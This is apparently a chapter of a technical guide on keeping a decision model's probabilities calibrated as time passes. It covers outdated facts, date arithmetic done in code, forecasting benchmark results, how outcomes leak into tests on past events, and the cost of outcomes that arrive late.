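The Suez Canal opened in 1869, and that answer won't change, but the answers to many other questions depend on the date. A company may have replaced its chief executive since the model's knowledge cutoff. Whether an invoice is overdue depends on today's date. The question of whether a central bank will raise interest rates next month has no answer yet. Jev returns the same fields for all three kinds of question, but each kind needs a different remedy.

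### Facts that change after the cutoff

Suppose a model names a company's head of sales with a probability of 0.97, and 97% of such answers were right at the cutoff. The simplest way to adjust for age is to give facts of this kind a half-life of h years, meaning that half of those still true at any moment will have changed h years later. The share unchanged after t years is then 2^(−t/h), so

P(right after t years) = P(right at the cutoff) × 2^(−t/h)

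With a half-life of four years, the 0.97 shrinks like this:

| Years since the cutoff | Facts unchanged | Probability that the answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

A program with a threshold of 0.9 should stop acting on this answer after about five months, but the model will keep returning 0.97 because its weights stay the same.

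The formula leaves out changes that make a wrong answer right, as when the model names a deputy who later gets the job. In this example, only 3% of the answers were wrong to begin with and 41% of the facts change within three years, so including these changes would add at most 0.03 × 0.41, or about 0.01.

A constant half-life is a worse assumption for facts that change on a schedule. The host of the latest Summer Olympics changes every four years. If the Games took place just before the cutoff, the answer will still be correct three years later, but if they took place three years before it, the answer will be out of date after one year. The formula gives the answer a 59% chance of lasting three years in both cases.

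Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, measured how quickly answers go out of date for real search questions whose answers depend on the date. Between 2018 and 2021, 48% of the answers changed, a half-life of a little over three years. They tested two systems trained on the 2018 answers. T5 uses only what it learned in training, while DPR looks up passages in a copy of Wikipedia, which in this test was as old as the training data.

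| | T5, 2018 answers | T5, 2021 answers | DPR, 2018 answers | DPR, 2021 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 36.0% | 17.4% | 37.9% | 17.1% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy above a threshold set for 55% in 2018 | 55.0% | 27.2% | 55.0% | 22.4% |

Multiplying the 2018 accuracies by 52%, the share of answers that hadn't changed, gives 18.7% and 19.7%, close to the measured figures. Accuracy on answers above the threshold fell by about half or more, so high confidence didn't indicate that a fact would last. Both systems are far weaker than current models, but any model with a training cutoff has the same problem.

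To correct for age, a developer needs a separate estimate of how long each fact stays true, because a company's share price usually changes more often than its chief executive. Zhang and Choi trained small language models to predict this duration from a fact's wording alone. Predicting how long LeBron James will stay with his team, for example, requires identifying him as a basketball player and taking into account that players often change teams every few years. The training data came from dated entries in Wikidata, a public database, and from durations mentioned in news articles.

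The predicted durations were within three years of the truth for 65% of facts, compared with 11% for a baseline that always predicts the average duration. The average error was still about eight years, probably because a few very long-lasting facts account for much of it. When Zhang and Choi lowered a system's confidence in facts that had probably expired, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 50% to 60%.

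A simpler task is to sort questions by whether their answers change over time. EverGreenQA, a 2025 dataset, labels questions in seven languages this way and was used to train a small classifier. A typed decision model could try the same task with a Noul, such as "Will the right answer to this question be the same in five years?", and the developer's code could send questions whose answers are likely to change to a search engine.

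Correcting for the age of training data is harder with Jev because developers outside TypeSafe know only that the data end before the model's release. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) lists the cutoff as undisclosed. A list of options can also be out of date, for example if it leaves out a newly hired head of sales.

The usual remedy is to look up the current fact and put it in the state, so that the model doesn't have to answer from memory. This works only if the supplied text is current. Yang and colleagues found that Jev followed an outdated summary over a log that contradicted it in 68% of cases when the log was 1,000 tokens long, and in 93% when it was 20,000. When the log contained two changes, Jev tended to be more confident when it followed the outdated summary than when it answered correctly (its confidence separated right from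 wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.26, where chance is 0.5). Developers should therefore check a document's age in code before sending it.

### Questions that need today's date

The ticket about the bounced payout mentions a Friday deadline but has no date. It clearly needs a reply today if today is Thursday, but it may be able to wait if today is Monday. Without the date, a model can at best average over the days on which such tickets arrive.

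Suppose tickets like this one arrive equally often on each working day, and the share that need a reply the same day is 0.70 on Mondays, 0.80 on Tuesdays, 0.95 on Wednesdays and 1.00 on Thursdays and Fridays. The average is

(0.70 + 0.80 + 0.95 + 1.00 + 1.00) / 5 = 0.89

A model that returns 0.89 every day is calibrated over the week but gives the wrong probability on each day. Recalibration can't fix this, because the model's input is the same whichever day it is, but adding the date to the state can. The labelled examples need dates too, because anyone labelling an old ticket has to know which day "today" was.

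A model that is given the current date and time can still fail to compare them correctly with other times. Cronofy (2026), a scheduling company, found when building an assistant that text models have no access to the current time unless the developer supplies it. With the current time in the prompt, the assistant began to interpret "next Tuesday" correctly. But given a list of the day's events and their times, it still couldn't reliably tell that the nine o'clock meeting was over.

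According to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026), TypeSafe warns in its documentation that Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic. This fits the errors that Yang and colleagues found on questions about policies and dates.

### Computing dates in code

Ordinary code compares dates without error, so the solution is to give Jev only the part of a question that requires reading. *How Jev is teaching the world about software engineering again* (Jackson, 2026) quotes TypeSafe's advice: "Keep deterministic work in code. It is reliable and cheap." In a TypeSafe example included in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and the application checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit.

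Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery. A customer whose parcel arrived on 28 October writes on 2 December to ask for their money back. A Noul named `wants_refund` covers the message, and code does the rest. In the response format that Copes (2026), in *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, documents, this takes a few lines:

```
days = (date(2026, 12, 2) - date(2026, 10, 28)).days   # 35

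if answers["wants_refund"]["noul"] > 0.9 and days <= 30:
    approve_refund()
else:
    send_to_person()
```

If the developer had instead asked Jev whether the customer was entitled to a refund, the probability would have combined uncertainty about the message with the risk of miscounting the 35 days. With the code above, the only uncertainty is whether the customer wants a refund, which a developer can test on labelled messages.

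Dates are harder to handle when they are in the customer's own words. BoundaryML's *Dates, Times, and LLMs* (2025), a podcast episode about text models, recommends having the model label each expression as an absolute date ("4 December"), a relative one ("next Friday") or a recurring one ("every Monday"). The developer supplies the date of the message, and code calculates the result. Jev can't write a date, but it can do this labelling with Choices. One Choice could select the weekday and another the week, and code could then find the day in a calendar.

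Some uncertainty remains even then, because people use these words differently. In a message written on Wednesday 2 December, "next Friday" could mean 4 or 11 December. A calibrated probability is useful here because the uncertainty is about what the customer meant. If Jev gives the two dates almost equal probabilities, the program can ask the customer or use the earlier date.

### What a probability means before the outcome

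No document contains the answer to a question about the future, and a forecast of 0.7 isn't yet right or wrong. It can still describe how strongly the information available when it was made supports the event. Once the outcomes of enough events forecast at 0.7 are known, people can also check whether those forecasts were calibrated.

A forecast depends on what information was public on the date it was made. In one question from FABench, Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the forecaster has to predict on 1 July 2026 whether the first official estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will be above 0.6%. The quarter had ended the day before, but the statistics office didn't publish the estimate until 13 August.

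Good forecasts change as news arrives, but the forecaster can't know in advance which way. Suppose today's forecast is 0.6, and tomorrow's news will move it to either 0.8 or 0.3. The chance of the move to 0.8 has to be 0.6, because

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

A forecaster who expects to give a probability of 0.7 tomorrow should give 0.7 today. Testers can use this rule to check a model's forecasts before any outcome is known. If the forecasts rise on average from one week to the next over many unrelated questions, the earlier ones were probably too low.

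Once the outcomes are known, testers can use the Brier score. FABench converts it to a scale on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50.

### Forecasts from typed decision models and text models

FABench has 287 questions, all set on 1 July 2026, on subjects from company earnings to the weather. Wang and colleagues gave them to two typed decision models, Jev 1.13.0 and StartLux-Decision 27B, and to eight text models. Every model received the question, usually some background, and the rule for deciding the outcome. The text models also answered the same questions with a search tool that returned only material from before 1 July. These are some of the results:

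| | Brier Index without search | Brier Index with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 57.2 |
| StartLux-Decision 27B | 50.5 | Not tested |
| Always 0.5 | 50.0 | – |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 49.0 | Not tested |

Jev did slightly worse than a forecaster who always says 0.5. With 287 questions, a gap of one point could easily be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that Jev's probabilities contain useful information about the future. The answer was yes for 62% of the questions. Someone who knew only that and always said 0.62 would have scored about 51.5, ahead of both typed models.

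The text models weren't much better without search. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the text of 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, which is 11% to 15% better than the score of about 0.216 from always forecasting the overall share of yeses. Newer versions did no better, and a small Qwen model did worse than the constant forecast.

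Search helped every text model in FABench, by 3.4 points on average. The gain depended mainly on how many pages a model read, and little on how well it forecast without search. Claude Opus 5.5 forecast best without tools but read less than one page per question, so it gained only 2.4 points. Kimi K3 read nearly seven pages per question and gained 5.8 points.

Evidence can replace an outdated assumption, as it did in a question about the Bank of Korea's interest rate. The bank had left the rate unchanged many times in a row, and models without search gave another hold in July a probability of 0.60 to 0.83. News from before the forecast date reported a split vote and faster inflation, and models that could search gave a hold a probability of at most 0.30. The bank raised the rate.

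But search can't correct an error that all the published forecasts share. Forecasts agreed that Disney's new *Moana* would take well over $56.6 million in its first weekend, and the models gave this a probability between 0.72 and 0.99. The film took $43.1 million. On 76 of the 287 questions, the models' average Brier score was worse than a constant forecast of 0.5 would have earned, both with and without search.

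Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, followed 230 Polymarket events over time, with 12 text models forecasting each event on several dates. With research tools, the average Brier score fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without them it stayed flat, because the models had nothing new to learn from. (Most of these events have more than two possible outcomes, so the scores aren't comparable with those above.)

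The two studies differ on whether models can match the betting market. In Forecast-Dojo, the market did better than the best model, scoring 0.498 against 0.546 (lower is better). In FABench, six of the eight models with search came within about three points of the market or beat it on the 54 questions that had a market price. The choice of markets may explain part of the difference, because a price that few people have bet on is easier to match. Ye and colleagues selected events with regular trading for Forecast-Dojo, while half of the Polymarket contracts in FABench had attracted less than about $10,000 in bets.

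These results suggest that a developer who wants forecasts from Jev should first collect recent evidence and put it in the state. Wang and colleagues didn't test Jev that way, so how much its forecasts would improve is unknown. Jev has difficulty combining many similar records, which could limit the improvement.

### How tests on past events leak answers

Waiting for events to happen takes months, so most testers use past events and try to hide the outcomes from the model. The outcomes can still leak in several ways.

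A model may have learned the answers to past questions in training. Li and colleagues compare questions that resolved before 2025 with questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, and treat the later group as unknown to the Claude models. But their table lists cutoffs after that date for three of the four models, the latest in January 2026, so those models may have seen some of the outcomes. Only Claude Opus 4.1 has an earlier cutoff, March 2025. It had the best score in the later group, 0.183, so leaked outcomes probably don't explain the models' small advantage over the constant forecast.

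FABench's questions date from after the stated training cutoffs of the GPT and Claude models. TypeSafe released Jev in September, when some of the outcomes were already public, and has not disclosed its cutoff, so nobody outside the company can rule out that Jev was trained on them. Jev's score shows no sign of a benefit from any such training.

Search tools can also reveal outcomes. An old news article may now appear beside recent headlines, and a search engine may rank a page highly because of what happened later. Wang and colleagues therefore built an archive of 20.1 million news pages saved before 1 July. For live web pages, they had a language model judge whether the text was older than the forecast date, without showing it the question or the answer. The model rejected 16% of about 300,000 pages. The archive alone, which can't contain later news, produced about four fifths of the gain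 from search, so leaks can't account for most of that gain.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Some testers generate questions from articles that report the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite one such set in which more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer before editing. FABench also has this problem to some degree, because the software that wrote some of its questions had access to later news.

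Scoring forecasts before their deadlines can also bias the results. A question about whether something will happen by 31 December can be resolved as yes at any time, but as no only at the deadline. Suppose 100 such events each have a 30% chance of happening within six months, spread evenly over that time. After three months, about 15 have happened and the other questions are still undecided. A tester who scores only the decided questions will find that the events forecast at 0.30 all happened, even though the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

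FABench may have some of this bias. Its deadlines run up to 184 days after 1 July, but it includes only questions settled by mid-September, which may be one reason 62% of its answers are yes. This bias makes low forecasts look worse than they were. Testers can avoid it by waiting until every question in a group has passed its deadline, then scoring the whole group together.

### Which guarantees survive a change

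Suppose a company's billing team handled failed payouts until December, when a new payments team took over. The right answer for a failed-payout ticket is now payments instead of billing, even if the wording is the same. No method that uses only labels from before the change can guarantee calibrated probabilities for tickets after it. Suppose a second company has identical old labels but made no change. The method would give both companies the same probabilities for the same new ticket. If 0.97 for billing is right for the company that made no change, it is badly wrong for the other.

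A guarantee can survive in a weaker form if the developer has a limit on how much has changed. Take the earlier threshold, for which 300 labelled tickets showed that at most 3.9% of accepted answers were wrong. Suppose the mix of tickets is the same as before, and the right answer has changed for at most 5% of the accepted ones. Every error is now either an answer that was already wrong or one whose right answer has changed, so the error rate is at most

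3.9% + 5% = 8.9%

The same argument lowers a 90% guarantee for conformal prediction sets to 85%. If the answers stay the same but the mix of tickets changes, the error rate can at most double, to 7.8%, as long as no kind of ticket has become more than twice as common among the accepted ones.

A developer can't work out these limits from the old labels alone. If facts have a half-life of four years, about 5% of them change in three and a half months, but that figure depends on the half-life being right. Rechecking some of the old labels is more reliable. If a developer draws 59 of the accepted cases at random and finds that none of the right answers has changed, they can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the answers to all the accepted cases have changed, by the same calculation as for 59 answers without an error. Together with the original bound, this means that the 8.9% figure holds with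 at least 90% confidence.

If the world can change in any way, only the long-run guarantees of Foster and Vohra's randomised forecaster and of adaptive conformal prediction still hold. The versions described earlier receive each outcome before the next case, which is rarely possible with forecasts.

### What delayed outcomes cost

The deadlines in FABench are typically about two months after the forecast. A company that makes 100 such forecasts a week will have about 900 waiting for an outcome at any time. If its error rate rises from 5% to 20%, it will typically make about 135 extra mistakes before it learns the outcome of the first affected forecast.

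The delay also weakens the long-run guarantee. With a target of one miss in ten and steps of 0.01, adaptive conformal prediction misses at most 10.9% of 10,000 cases if every outcome arrives immediately. If 900 cases are always awaiting outcomes, the worst case is a sudden change after which all 900 sets miss before the method can respond. That is 810 more misses than the 90 the target allows. With this delay, the adjustment rule implies an upper limit of about 18% on the share of misses.

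More data eventually make up for this, because the possible excess stays at roughly 800 misses as the number of cases grows. But restoring the original precision takes about 90,000 outcomes, or 17 years at 100 a week. The limit describes the worst possible sequence of events, and most real changes are milder. Still, few developers will keep the same model for even two years. TypeSafe replaced version 1.13 of Jev with 1.14 before a six-month forecast made with the old version could have reached its deadline.

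Developers can shorten the wait for outcomes by adding questions that resolve sooner. A company that forecasts whether customers will cancel within a year could also forecast whether they will cancel within a month, and would detect some problems eleven months earlier. But a model that is well calibrated on the one-month question may not be on the one-year question, because events that take longer to develop may have different causes.
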